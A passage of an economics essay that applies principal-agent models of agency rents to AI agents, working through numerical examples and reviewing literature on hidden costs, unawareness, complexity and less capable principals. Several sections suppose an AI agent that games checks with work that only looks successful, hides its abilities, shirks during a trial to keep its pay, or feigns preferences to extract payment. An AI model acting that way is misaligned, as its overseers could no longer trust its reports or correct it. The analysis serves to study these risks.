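Critics of efficiency-wage models have objected that workers could pay for their jobs, either through a fee or by posting a bond that the firm keeps if it catches them shirking. Workers may not have the money, and borrowing it does not help if they can go bankrupt. Shapiro and Stiglitz, who had already discussed bonds, thought it a more fundamental problem that a firm could falsely accuse a worker and keep his bond, since outsiders cannot easily check. Wages that rise with seniority have the same weakness, because a firm can dismiss people just before the high pay begins. A firm that cares about its reputation has some reason to be honest, but applicants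 often do not know whom it has fired or whether it was right to. The entry fee in the numerical example is safer, at least if a court can tell whether the task succeeded, because the principal keeps the fee in any case and so gains nothing by accusing the agent of shirking.

The result also holds when firms can offer contracts other than a flat wage. In *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, MacLeod and Malcomson consider the most general form of implicit contract, which rests partly on promises that no court will enforce. They find that when there are more workers than vacancies, the surplus from employment goes to the workers who have jobs. The published version (MacLeod and Malcomson, 1989) traces the unemployment in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model to the need for such a contract to be self-enforcing, meaning that both sides must want to keep it. A firm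 that can replace anyone at once loses little by ending the relationship, so the contract is self-enforcing only if the worker would lose something by ending it.

### When the agent's cost is hidden

An agent can also earn a rent without shirking, even if it has plenty of money, when it knows what the work costs and the principal does not. Suppose *x* units of output are worth 20√*x* to the principal, so each additional unit is worth less to her than the last. A cheap agent can produce a unit for 1 and a costly agent for 2. The agent knows which type it is, but the principal thinks the two types are equally likely.

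If she knew the agent's cost, she would order output until another unit was worth no more to her than it cost. At *x* units, another one is worth about 10/√*x*. She would order 100 units from a cheap agent and pay 100, or 25 units from a costly agent and pay 50, so neither would earn a rent.

Now suppose that she offers both contracts and lets the agent choose. A cheap agent will choose the one she meant for a costly agent. It receives 50 for 25 units that cost it only 25 to make, so it gains 25. To persuade it to make the 100 units instead, she has to leave it at least as large a gain, which means paying 125. In general, a cheap agent can always pass itself off as a costly one and pocket the difference in cost on every unit, so its rent is

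(difference in unit cost) × (output asked of the costly agent)

A costly agent gets no rent, because it has nothing to gain by posing as a cheap one.

The formula suggests a way to save money. If the principal orders less from a costly agent, she can pay a cheap agent less. Let *m* be the chance that the agent is cheap. One more unit from a costly agent brings her 10/√*x* − 2, with probability 1 − *m*. It also raises the cheap agent's rent by 1, with probability *m*. She should stop where the two balance:

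(1 − *m*)(10/√*x* − 2) = *m*

With even odds, this gives 10/√*x* = 3, so she orders about 11.1 units from a costly agent instead of 25. The cheap agent's rent is also about 11.1, because the unit costs differ by 1. She still orders 100 units from a cheap agent, since cutting that order would not reduce the rent. Her average gain is 66.7, compared with 75 if she knew the agent's cost. Of the 8.3 difference, about 5.6 is average rent. The other 2.8 is agency loss from units that were worth making but that she does not order from a costly agent.

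If she is 90% sure that the agent is cheap, the same condition gives 10/√*x* = 11. She orders only 0.83 units from a costly agent, and the cheap agent's rent falls to 0.83. The rent falls even though the agent is now more likely to be the kind that earns one. A principal who rarely meets costly agents loses little by ordering almost nothing from them, and a cheap agent then gains little by posing as one. Her average shortfall from not knowing the cost is now about 4.1, of which 0.74 is rent and 3.35 is agency loss, so measuring only the rent would miss most of the shortfall.

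An entry fee can remove this rent too, but only if the agent agrees to it before learning its own cost. With even odds, the principal could charge 12.5 for the right to choose between 125 for 100 units and 50 for 25 units. The agent then breaks even on average, and the principal gets the full 75. But if the agent's cost turns out to be high, it loses 12.5, so it must again be able to bear a loss.

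Wei Dai's intuition about competition is correct in this model. If two low-cost agents bid against each other in an open auction, they will undercut each other until the payment just covers their cost, even though the principal doesn't know what either agent's cost is. A low bid does no harm here because the principal can count the units, but when effort is hidden, a low bid changes how hard the agent works.

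### The ceiling on rents

How large can the rent get? In the hidden-action model, the principal never has to buy hard work. If she pays nothing, the agent accepts (its outside option is zero), shirks, and still succeeds with probability *q*. That gives her *qV* on average. She will therefore offer the bonus only if it leaves her at least as well off:

*p*(*V* − *w*) ≥ *qV*

This means that *pw*, the agent's average pay, is at most (*p* − *q*)*V*. Since the rent is *pw* − *c*,

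rent ≤ (*p* − *q*)*V* − *c*

The right-hand side is the surplus that hard work adds. In the example it is 40 − 10 = 30, and the rent of 10 is well below it.

If getting hard work would require a rent above this limit, the principal does not pay for it. Suppose success is worth only 40. Hard work then adds 16 in value at a real cost of 10, so it is still worth doing. But the principal would have to pay 20 for it, so she lets the agent shirk. The rent is zero and the agency loss is 6.

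The agent's share of the whole surplus has a tighter limit of one half. The rent equals *qw*, the average bonus the agent would get by shirking. The principal keeps at least *qV* and would never promise a bonus *w* larger than *V*, so she always gets at least as much as the agent.

This second limit assumes that failure costs the principal nothing. If each failure did 100 worth of damage, she would rather have no agent than a shirking one, and her fallback would be zero instead of *qV*. The rent could then equal the entire surplus, as it would if hard work also cost the agent 30. It could not exceed the surplus, because she would then refuse to hire.

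A similar limit applies when the agent's cost is hidden. The principal could refuse to deal with high-cost agents, and a low-cost agent would then have nobody to imitate and would earn no rent. She deals with high-cost agents only if the average surplus they bring her is at least as large as the average rent that low-cost agents earn as a result. If the two types are equally likely, the average surplus is 22.2 and the average rent is 5.6.

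All these limits assume that the principal knows the possible costs and results and how likely each one is. She may still lose money on a particular task, but not on average.

An agent's gain also depends on its bargaining power. Laffont and Martimort give all the bargaining power to the principal and leave bargaining to game theory. An agent that could dictate terms would demand the full 100 for each success and take the whole surplus of 70. It could do this even if the principal saw everything it did, so most of its gain would come from its bargaining power and would not be agency rent. The principal would still be no worse off than without the agent.

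None of these proofs assumes any limit on the agent's intelligence. Hanson points out that the usual models contain agents who reason perfectly and yet earn modest rents. But no agent in these models could take more than the surplus, however clever it was, because the principal understands her situation and can say no. Modest rents therefore follow partly from what economists assume about principals, and to that extent they are not evidence that clever agents take little.

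The rent of 10 is within the ceiling of 30, but its size depends on how often an agent succeeds while shirking, what the work costs the agent and how much the agent can afford to lose. The ceiling no longer holds if the agent can take an action the principal has not thought of.

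## How the size of the rent changes with the assumptions

In the numerical example, the agent earns a rent of 10 out of a surplus of 70, or about a seventh. Carlier and Davidson argued in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that existing models are too brittle to support such a figure for an AI agent doing similar work. A model is *brittle* if small changes in its assumptions change its answer by a large factor or reverse its sign. Carlier and Davidson therefore expected no general answer to how big the rents of AI agents will be, only answers for particular tasks.

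Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont acknowledge in their textbook *Contract Theory* that "very few general results can be obtained about the form of optimal contracts." Economists get sharper answers by assuming more about the case at hand. The quotation is about the form of contracts, but the rent is whatever the best contract leaves the agent, so a result that changes one will usually change the other. A theory this sensitive to assumptions can still be useful for identifying problems, because that only requires knowing which features of a relationship matter. Kolt uses principal-agent theory in this way, though he counts it among the "robust analytic frameworks" for AI agents.

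### Changing one assumption at a time

The formula for the rent, *qc* / (*p* − *q*), can also be written as

rent = *c* / (*p*/*q* − 1)

So the rent depends only on the agent's cost of hard work and the factor by which hard work raises the chance of success. In the example, hard work doubles the chance of success from 40% to 80%, and the rent equals the cost of the work. Each row of the table changes the example in one respect.

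| Change to the example | Bonus | Rent | Principal's gain | Agency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| Shirking succeeds 20% of the time | 16.7 | 3.3 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Shirking succeeds 50% of the time | 33.3 | 16.7 | 53.3 | 0 |
| Shirking succeeds 55% of the time | none | 0 | 55 | 15 |
| Hard work costs the agent 15 | 37.5 | 15 | 50 | 0 |
| An audit exposes half of all successes by shirkers | 16.7 | 3.3 | 66.7 | 0 |
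| One bonus for two tasks, if both succeed (per task) | 41.7 for the pair | 3.3 | 66.7 | 0 |
| The same, but the agent learns the first result before starting the second task (per task) | 43.75 for the pair | 5 | 62 | 3 |

Over most of this range, the rent is sensitive to *q* but does not jump. Raising *q* by 1% from its original value of 0.4 raises the rent by about 2%, and halving *q* cuts the rent to a third. But when *q* passes about 0.517, the principal stops paying for hard work and the agent's rent drops from 18.3 to zero. Near that point, an economist who could estimate *q* only to within a couple of percentage points would not know which rent to predict. The principal is almost indifferent between the two arrangements there, so the surplus falls by about 18, almost exactly what the agent loses.

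The audit works by making payment better evidence of hard work. An agent that shirks still succeeds 40% of the time but is now paid only 20% of the time, while an agent that works is never penalised. An audit that rejected half of all successes regardless of effort would not help the principal, because the agent would need a bonus of 50 instead of 25 and its rent would still be 10.

Paying for two tasks together has a similar effect. An agent that works on both collects the joint bonus 64% of the time, and one that shirks on both collects it 16% of the time. Because working now makes payment four times as likely, the rent on the pair falls from 20 to 6.7. With ten tasks and a single bonus of about 932 for succeeding at all of them, the total rent would be only 0.1. This assumes the agent doesn't mind going unpaid nine times out of ten. It also assumes the agent doesn't learn any results until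 it has finished all the tasks. If it finds out that the first of two tasks has failed, it shirks on the second because it can no longer earn the bonus. With one agent, the principal's best option is then to leave it a rent of 10 on the pair and accept that it will shirk on the second task a fifth of the time.

The example can also test Hanson's presumption that rents grow in proportion to what people do through agents. If success is worth 200 and hard work costs 20, both the surplus and the rent double, as he supposed. If only the value of success doubles, the rent stays at 10 and its share of the surplus falls. If both double but the bigger task is also harder to judge, so that a shirker succeeds half the time, the rent is 33.3 out of 140, or 24% of the surplus instead of 14%. The principal still gains more than she did from the smaller task, 106.7 instead of 60. Proportional scaling therefore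 requires that the ratio of *p* to *q* stay the same as tasks get larger.

### Work that nobody measures

In the example the principal sees everything about the result that she cares about. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied agents with several duties, only some of which anyone can measure. They introduced the problem with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of the idea expected teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and spoken English in favour of the basic skills that the tests cover. (In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her students the answers.)

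If time spent on one duty leaves less time for the others, a bonus for the measured duty draws the agent away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the harder it is to measure the other duties, the weaker the case for the bonus. The best contract can be a fixed wage even if the principal can measure one duty well and the agent would respond strongly to a reward for it.

Suppose that without a bonus, the agent in the example spends its time on careful checking that costs it nothing and that nobody can measure. The checking is worth 25 to the principal, but an agent that works hard for the bonus has no time for it. The bonus would raise her gain on the measured task by 20, from 40 to 60, but she would lose the 25 from checking. She therefore pays no bonus, and the rent falls from 10 to zero. The surplus is 65, compared with 70 if the agent worked hard on the measured task, so the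 agency loss is 5.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's result is about such losses, not rents. In their model, the joint surplus is the benefit of the work, minus the agent's effort and the cost to the agent of bearing risk. The contract's fixed payment, which may be negative, only divides this surplus between the two parties. A principal who makes the offer can therefore set the fixed payment so that the agent gets no rent, however badly the contract measures the work. The example differs only because its agent has no money.

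They also found that a principal can restrict the agent's other activities instead of rewarding the work she wants. An employer can let a salesperson on commission do some private business during working hours, because the commission gives him a reason to return to his job. A bureaucrat on a fixed wage has no such incentive, so his employer should be stricter. An operator who blocks an AI agent from most websites and tools is using the same remedy. If it works, it reduces what the agent could gain by neglecting the task, without a bonus.

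### Actions missing from the principal's list

The models so far give the principal a complete list of the agent's possible actions. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) gives her an incomplete list. She knows some of the possible actions, suspects there are others, and has no idea how likely they are, so she judges each contract by the worst average payoff it could bring her. This differs from the unawareness in Daniel Garrett's carbon dioxide example because Carroll's principal knows that her list has gaps.

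Carroll proved that the principal gets the best guarantee by paying the agent a fixed share of output. Suppose she offers a third, and one of the known actions would earn the agent $400 on average after its costs. The agent will choose an unknown action only if it also earns at least $400. The principal keeps two dollars for every dollar she pays the agent, so she is sure of at least $800 on average, whichever action the agent chooses.

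A smaller share leaves her more of the output but gives the agent less reason to produce any. For a known action with average output *E* and cost *c*, the best share and the resulting guarantee are

share = √(*c*/*E*)

guarantee = (√*E* − √*c*)²

A cautious principal works out the guarantee for each known action and bases the contract on the highest. In the example, hard work has an average output of 80 and a cost of 10, which gives a guarantee of 33.4. Shirking has an average output of 40 and no cost, which gives a guarantee of 40 when the agent's share is practically zero. She therefore gives up on hard work, and the rent disappears. The usual bonus of 25 would bring her 60 if her list of actions were complete, but it guarantees only 30. If there are no unknown actions, her caution reduces the surplus by 30.

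A small change in the assumptions can change this answer greatly. Suppose that some unknown action might be worth 5 to the agent, for instance because it diverts computing time to a project of its own. A token share now guarantees the principal nothing, since the agent may prefer the diversion even if it produces no output. Carroll showed that the same formulas can handle such benefits if we add the possible benefit, here 5, to the cost of every known action. The principal should now base the contract on hard work and offer a bonus of 43.3. That guarantees her 25.7, and if the agent does work hard, its rent is 24.6. The possibility of a small private benefit has raised the rent from zero to more than twice its original size, even if no such action exists.

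The method stops working when the dangers are larger. If an unknown action could be worth 70 to the agent, no contract guarantees the principal anything, and Carroll warned that the model does not suit cases where the agent might steal all the output. The formulas also assume that the worst possible output is zero. If an unknown action could bring the agent 5 and also do damage of 1,000, even the best contract leaves the principal exposed to an average loss of about 99, and a principal this cautious would not hire the agent.

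Carroll called the assumption of limited liability crucial, because without it the principal could sell the task to the agent for 70 and have her money regardless of what the agent did. He also considered only principals who commit to a single contract or a menu, and he left open how much a principal could gain by choosing her contract at random. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* shows that fixed shares remain the best way to motivate the agent, but that drawing the share at random can raise the principal's guarantee by an arbitrarily large amount.

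### Agents who choose complicated work

So far the difficulty of the task has been fixed, but Biais and Landier let agents choose it. Their agents are fund managers who decide how complex a technique to learn at the start of a two-period career. A more complex technique may earn more for investors, but it has more steps that a manager can skip, so investors have to promise him more pay to make sure he does the work. Beyond some level of complexity, managers would still prefer a more complex technique even though investors would prefer a simpler one.

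Competition does not settle this in favour of the investors, even though there are more managers than jobs and the older managers know simpler techniques, because older managers are an imperfect substitute for young ones. An investor who hires a young manager for both periods can hold back most of his pay until the end and dismiss him without it if the first period goes badly, so the same rent motivates him in both periods. (The last row of the table works in the same way, with a rent of 10 on the pair of tasks, no more than for a single task.) An older manager has only one period left, so an investor who relies on older managers has to pay a full rent in each period. A young manager can therefore learn a more complex technique than older managers, ask for a larger rent, and still be the better bargain.

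Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An investor can earn 1 a period on her own or 2 a period through a manager, and both of them value next period's money at half of this period's. Let *b* be the manager's rent as a fraction of one period's output, which rises with the complexity of his technique. If techniques more complex than *b* = 0.1 bring in nothing extra, and it costs almost nothing to look for another manager, then each generation can raise *b* to

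*b* / (1 − *d*)

where *d* is the value today of a dollar next period. With *d* at one half, *b* doubles in each generation until the investor would do as well without a manager. It goes from 0.1 to 0.2, then to 0.4, and stops at 0.75. The manager's rent goes from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.8 to 1.5, and by then he has the entire surplus. If *d* were 0.1, the same process would take seventeen generations instead of three, because deferred pay is worth little to impatient managers and young ones would have less of an advantage.

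Managers in this model eventually take everything, even though investors make all the offers. Biais and Landier conclude in the published version (2020) that complexity and rents rise above the level that is best for society and for investors.

The outcome also depends on whether it costs an investor anything to look for another manager, since she learns how complex a manager's technique is only after meeting him. If searching costs even a cent, rents rise as described. She won't look for a slightly simpler manager when she expects them all to be alike, so no manager gains by being simpler. If searching is free, other outcomes are also possible, including one where managers of the same age undercut each other and complexity stays at the level investors want.

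Some evidence supports the general idea. Biais and Landier found that between 2010 and 2016, pay at American companies grew more in industries where complexity grew more. They measured complexity by the number of functions an executive performs and by how often the word "complexity" appears in a company's annual report. They do not claim causation, and the higher pay may be a return to skill.

Carlier and Davidson relied on an earlier version, Biais and Landier's *The (ir)resistible rise of agency rents* (2013), when they suggested that AI agents might earn more as tasks become more complex or harder to monitor. The part about monitoring applies to AI agents fairly easily, but the part about choosing complexity is less obvious, since a developer decides what an AI system learns to do. The model seems to fit developers better when they could make their products easier to check but earn more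 if they don't.

### When a machine does part of the work

A better tool can raise an agent's rent even if the agent doesn't change. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025), employers divide an investment project between a human worker and an AI system, and pay the worker only if the project succeeds. The worker, not the AI, earns the rent.

Suppose an improved system adds ten percentage points to the chance of success in the example, whether the worker works or shirks. A worker who works now succeeds 90% of the time, and one who shirks succeeds 50%. The difference is still 40 points, so the bonus stays at 25, but the worker collects it more often. His rent rises from 10 to 12.5, and his employer's gain rises from 60 to 67.5. Colliard and Zhao call this a free-riding effect, because the employer cannot reward the worker for success without also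 rewarding him for the machine's contribution. In an ordinary competitive market, by contrast, we would expect a machine that can do a worker's job to lower his pay.

The effect lasts only while the employer still wants the worker. With the original numbers, suppose the system learns to do the worker's part, though less well than he does, and succeeds 65% of the time by itself. The employer then gets 65 without the worker and 60 with him, so she lets him go and his rent drops to zero. Total surplus also drops, from 70 to 65, even though the technology has improved. This happens because she treats the worker's rent only as a cost when she decides.

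Colliard and Zhao checked whether their result holds under some changes to the model. If the worker and the machine need each other to complete each task, shirking spoils the machine's contribution as well. Success is then better evidence of work, so the rent is smaller, and it falls to zero if nothing gets done without the worker. If workers can secretly hand their tasks to the AI, they earn larger rents, because employers have to pay them not to. A better AI could then lower the rent, since employers have less reason to object to workers using it. Investors may also respond to better AI by moving money towards firms whose workers earn smaller rents, so the industry's total rent could rise or fall. Colliard and Zhao think improvements in general-purpose AI are more likely to lead to fewer jobs with a larger rent in each. They derive this prediction from theory and do not test it on pay data.

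### Hanson's reply

Hanson dismissed the charge of brittleness because critics could bring it against any theory. In the comments on Carlier and Davidson's essay, a reader answered that physics is good enough to send a probe to another planet, whereas practical results in economics are largely guesswork. Carlier and Davidson replied to Hanson that they objected only to inferring much about AI from brittle models of other situations. He answered that "brittle" and "limited" were exactly the generic complaints he meant.

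He is right that sensitivity alone is no objection. The path of a space probe is extremely sensitive to its launch speed, but mechanics can still predict the path because engineers can measure the speed. Sensitivity is likewise no objection to the theory of agency rents where someone can measure *p*, *q* and *c*. If a firm replaced a human bookkeeper with an AI agent that had the same *p*, *q* and *c*, and no more cash or unknown options than she had, the model would predict the same rent for both, however much the rent would change under other assumptions.

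The charge has force where AI agents differ from human ones in a quantity that the rent is sensitive to. Hanson's list in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* of what makes agency harder is a reasonable place to look for such quantities. (One entry, principals who can threaten more extreme outcomes, is surprising, because in the example a principal who could charge the agent 10 after a failure would eliminate the rent.) A critic has to identify such a difference, not just say that AI is new. He could argue, for example, that a language model that skips the work can produce a report that passes for a good one more often than a lazy human could, which would raise *q*. A defender of the models could answer that software leaves records that people do not, which makes audits cheaper and lowers the chance that a shirker gets paid. These effects would move the rent in opposite directions, and the table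 suggests that either could be large.

The models' brittleness is also no reason to expect enormous rents. Whatever the values of *p*, *q* and *c*, a principal who knows them keeps the rent under its ceiling, but the rent can easily change within that limit. Carlier and Davidson's criticism therefore counts against anyone who applies a typical rent from the literature to AI. It would also count against Hanson's remark that rents in the usual models are modest, if he meant it as a forecast.

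## Whether a more capable agent earns a larger rent

Suppose the agent in the numerical example improves, so that hard work costs it 1 instead of 10. A bonus of 2.5 for each success is now enough to make it work hard. The agent is worse off for having improved, because its rent falls from 10 to 1, while the principal's gain rises from 60 to 78. But if the principal doesn't know about the improvement, she keeps paying 25 for each success, and the agent's rent rises to 19.

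Hanson wrote in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists have not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, all else equal. Whether that is reassuring depends on what "smarter" means, because a more capable agent might do the work at a lower cost, know more, have more actions to choose from, or reason better than its principal, and these differences do not all change the rent in the same direction.

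### What "more capable" can mean

Hanson's proportional scaling, in which the rent doubles along with the value and cost of the work, describes a bigger task rather than a better agent. An agent that could do a task worth 200 at the original cost of 10 would still earn a rent of 10, although the surplus would grow from 70 to 150. If greater capability only lowered costs, the principal would do better than Hanson supposed.

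Better information for the agent can also lower its rent. The chances of success in the example fit a mixture of tasks: 40% succeed even if the agent shirks, 40% succeed only if it works, and 20% fail in any case. Suppose a new agent can tell which kind of task it faces before it starts. It will work only on the second kind, where work is certain to succeed, so a bonus of 10 covers its cost. It collects 10 for doing nothing on the easy tasks and breaks even on the others, so its average rent is 4, and the principal gets 72. Private knowledge of its own costs instead raises the agent's rent, as in the hidden-cost model.

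A more capable agent may also be better at producing work that looks right. Suppose shirking still leads to real success 40% of the time, but the result now passes for a success 50% of the time, and the principal learns the truth only after she has paid. She has to raise the bonus to 33.3 to get hard work, and the rent rises to 16.7. If shirked work passes 60% of the time, the bonus is 50 and the rent reaches its maximum of 30. She would then do equally well by paying nothing, so if shirked work passes any more often, she gives up on hard work and the rent drops to zero.

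The table compares a principal who knows about the agent's new ability with one who doesn't and keeps the bonus at 25.

| New ability | Rent if she knows | Her gain if she knows | Rent if she doesn't | Her gain if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard work costs 1 | 1 | 78 | 19 | 60 |
| Hard work succeeds 90% of the time | 8 | 72 | 12.5 | 67.5 |
| Agent can tell which tasks need work | 4 | 72 | 16 | 60 |
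| Shirked work passes half the time | 16.7 | 53.3 | 12.5 | 27.5 |

In the top three rows, the agent earns less than its original 10 if the principal knows what it can do and more if she doesn't, so it has a reason to hide its ability. The bottom row is different because a principal who knows about the fakery pays extra to prevent it.

The principal may not be able to tell from the results which kind of agent she has. The success rate is 80% whether the agent works at a cost of 1, works at a cost of 10, or works only where it needs to. She could cut the bonus for a while to see whether the success rate falls, but an agent that recognized the trial might shirk during it to protect its bonus.

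*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between an agent's accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and its reach (the actions available to it), and treats the agent's values separately. In this framework, an agent with greater reach also faces different problems from those its principal would have faced. For example, an AI system might enter high-stakes automated negotiations that she would never have been part of. She could prefer the system's judgement to her own on every given problem and still be right not to delegate, if delegating would leave her with worse problems. Herrmann and colleagues also prove that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if the agent's values are very close to hers. For a particular kind of task, however, greater accuracy or reach can make up for a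 considerable difference in values.

### A perfect reasoner with two choices

A commenter on Armstrong's post about deposed kings questioned what Hanson had inferred from the modest rents of "perfectly rational and thus infinitely smart agents". If every agent in these models is perfectly rational, economists have held rationality fixed and cannot have learned how more of it would affect rents. The commenter also suspected that the agents in these models have very few actions to choose from.

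That is true of the numerical example. The agent can only work or shirk, so any intelligence beyond what it needs to compare 0.8 × 25 − 10 with 0.4 × 25 does not help it.

Hanson's premise supports the narrower claim that when the principal knows all the agent's actions, flawless reasoning by the agent does her no harm and may help her. At a bonus of 25, working and shirking are equally good for the agent, so an agent that misjudged the comparison and worked only half the time would still earn 10, but the principal's gain would fall from 60 to 45.

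### Principals who reason less well than their agents

Studying the effect of an intelligence gap requires models in which the agent reasons better than the principal, but *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* reported only two papers with such models. The microeconomist Takuro Yamashita told Carlier and Davidson that economists could limit the principal's reasoning but mostly hadn't, "just because of the nature of the questions that have been asked." For instance, economists who study exploitative contracts want to know how a sophisticated firm profits from its customers' mistakes. The firm writes the contract, so it is the principal. Carlier and Davidson also quote a review of behavioural contract theory that found that in almost all applications the agent has psychological quirks and the principal is fully rational.

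Their conclusion rests largely on not having found something, but they did not describe their search, so nobody can repeat it. Hanson offered some informal support for the finding in another exchange, where he said that models with limited principals and perfectly rational agents did exist and did not show huge extra rents. When a reader asked which models he meant, he linked to a Google Scholar search and later to three papers. The reader reported that in all three, either the agent was the limited party or both parties were equally limited.

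Models in which the two parties understand different things have kept the usual arrangement, in which the principal understands more. In *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012), the agent may not know all its options. Auster (2013) pairs a fully aware principal with an unaware agent, and finds that the principal can exploit the agent's incomplete understanding by leaving it unaware. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) cites cooperation between people and AI as a motivation, but it also gives the principal the true model of the environment and the agent a mistaken one. In its simulations, the agent expects more from the contract than it gets, and the principal does better than she would if both had the true model. An agent with the better model would probably enjoy a similar advantage, but one can't work out its size by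 swapping the labels "principal" and "agent" in these results.

A few models do limit the principal. *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* (2021) restricts both parties' information in a simulated hidden-action problem. *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (Mu, Zheng and Trott, 2022) makes attention costly for the principal alone. The principal is a manager who sets pay for each level of output, and the more closely pay follows output, the more attention she needs. Mu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find her best policy. As the cost of attention rose, she chose flatter pay schedules and her profit fell. The employee was sometimes better off, and this happened over a wider range of attention costs when he was better at choosing the effort that served him best.

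In this model, a more capable agent gains more from an inattentive principal, but he doesn't necessarily cost her more. Her profit fell faster when the agent was prone to mistakes, because her attention then gave her less influence over what he did. She could also always pay him nothing, which takes no attention, so her payoff never fell below what she would get by doing that.

In a second simulation, with four employees of unknown ability, the manager's inattention hurt the employees. They could put in extra effort to seem more able than they were and get a higher wage later. When their effort was hard for the manager to check, they worked harder for essentially no extra pay. The manager in both simulations knows her own limits and plans around them, so she is very different from a principal who has misunderstood her situation.

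The principal in *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023) is easier to fool. She doesn't know how much the agent likes each of several actions, so she offers different payments over time and learns from what it chooses. In one example, three actions are worth 1, 8 and 2 to her and 0, 4 and 3 to the agent. Both prefer the second action, so she gets 8 and the agent gets 4 without her having to pay anything.

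Suppose the agent behaves from the start as if the third action were worth 9.5 to it. The principal concludes that she must pay 5.5 to get the second action. She pays, because that leaves her with 2.5 and the third action would bring her only 2. The agent now gets 9.5 instead of 4. The total is still 12, but the agent has gained 5.5 in rent by pretending.

The agent can gain only so much from the pretence, because the principal can always let it take the third action for nothing and so will never pay more than 6 for the second. The agent also has to know what each action is worth to her and how she sets her payments. *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023), which describes a similar model, notes that agents who know less about the principal can extract less. The principal might also detect the pretence if she knew a little more. For example, if she knew that the agent's three values were 0, 3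 and 4, but not which action each belonged to, she could tell that a claim of 9.5 was false.

### Young rulers and their advisers

Hanson's imaginary twelve-year-old monarch is a principal of limited understanding, and there are similar historical cases. Edward V was twelve when Richard III deposed him in 1483. Armstrong's examples also included the Guangxu Emperor of China, whom the Empress Dowager Cixi put under house arrest in 1898. His case is weaker because, although he became emperor as a small child, he was 27 by then.

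Armstrong's examples are all failures, so they can't show how often an able regent hands over a prosperous kingdom. When a reader raised this selection problem, Armstrong replied that he used children only because Hanson had, and chose depositions because economists rarely list them among agency problems.

Comparing child rulers with adult ones, as the reader proposes, wouldn't quite test Hanson's claim either, because it varies the ruler and leaves the advisers much the same. Hanson asked what happens when the same child has abler advisers. A historian would have to compare able regents with mediocre ones and separate the effect of ability from that of position. Richard had a claim to the throne and armed men to back it, and a cleverer tutor with neither would have been less of a threat to Edward.

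Even good data might leave both men partly right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an able regent raises the crown's income from 100 to 120 but also raises the chance that the child ruler is deposed, and left with nothing, from 5% to 10%. The child's average income rises from 95 to 108, as Hanson suspected it would, but the child is twice as likely to lose the throne. Another reader made this distinction in a comment on Armstrong's post, saying that Hanson had answered a question about the average AI agent, while Christiano was worried about the chance that at least one powerful system turns dangerous. The average is a good measure for thousands of small tasks, but a poor one when a single failure could be permanent.

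### Actions the principal has not thought of

*Moral Hazard With Unawareness* (Zhao, 2008) added unawareness to the standard hidden-action model. Either party may be unaware of some of its own actions or the other's, the principal may be wrong about what the agent is aware of, and either may be surprised after signing the contract. A king who knows that regents sometimes seize thrones is not unaware in this sense.

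The numerical example shows what can happen. Suppose the agent discovers a trick that costs it 2 and makes the task look like a success 90% of the time. The trick produces nothing of value and does the principal some harm *D*, which she notices only after she has paid. At a bonus of 25 the agent's average gain from the trick is

0.9 × 25 − 2 = 20.5

This is more than the 10 it would get by working, so it uses the trick. The principal pays 22.5 on average, gets nothing in return, and suffers the harm *D*, so her average loss is 22.5 + *D*.

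The agent's rent is 20.5 however large *D* is. If *D* is 1,000, the rent is 2% of what the principal loses. The ceiling on rents no longer holds, because the surplus is negative and the rent is positive, but someone who looked only at the rent would not notice a problem. The 90% success rate would even look like an improvement on the 80% the principal expected.

If the principal had known about the trick, she would have stopped paying for success. No bonus could make the agent work, because the trick costs it less than working and looks successful more often. Without a bonus, the agent shirks, she gets 40, and its rent is zero. Learning about the trick is therefore worth 62.5 + *D* to her.

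Carlier and Davidson suggest that it may be more realistic to suppose that the principal suspects something could go wrong without knowing what. In the example, let her think there is some chance that the agent has a trick of this kind. She should keep the bonus only if that chance is below

20 / (82.5 + *D*)

This is about 11% for a harm of 100 and 1.8% for a harm of 1,000. She can use the formula to work out how cautious to be, but she first has to estimate the harm and its probability by other means, and people who disagree about AI risk mostly disagree about those two numbers.

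This is the main reason Carlier and Davidson gave for expecting little from unawareness models. They mention the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks designers can easily avoid harmful actions by adding simple terms to the objective. If he built a very capable system that way, he could not use an agency model to check whether those terms ruled out every harmful action. Garrett, who had called the conclusion of his climate example immediate, added that nobody should read the economists' work as showing that such perverse incentives cannot arise.

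The threshold above is a small example of the simple but useful models that Hanson defended. He also argued that ordinary human delegation must involve much unawareness, and that economists would have strong reason to add it to their models if leaving it out missed a large share of real agency problems. He concluded that anyone worried about AI should either build models that include unawareness or claim that unawareness of AI is very different in kind or scale. One respondent accepted that the familiar story of sudden disaster implies a different scale, and that this counts somewhat against the story, but added that one would expect a different scale if a large gap in intelligence opened up suddenly. The disagreement therefore depends on how likely such a gap is.

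An unaware principal may learn from the agent what she has overlooked. Francetich and Schipper (2020), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who has not thought of some events that affect her supplier's costs. Some types of supplier gain by telling her about these events before she offers a contract, others do not, and she can learn something about the supplier from whether it tells her.

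The earlier hidden-cost example suggests which agents would stay quiet. The principal thought that a unit cost the agent either 1 or 2, and she offered about 111 for 100 units or about 22 for 11 units. If the agent has found a way to make a unit for 0.5, it takes the larger order and earns a rent of about 61, compared with 11 for an agent with a cost of 1, so it has no reason to mention its discovery. An agent with a cost of 2 earns no rent under this menu. It might well tell her that bad weather can raise the cost to 3, since she may then have to leave it a rent to stop it from falsely blaming the weather.

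### Testing agents before trusting them

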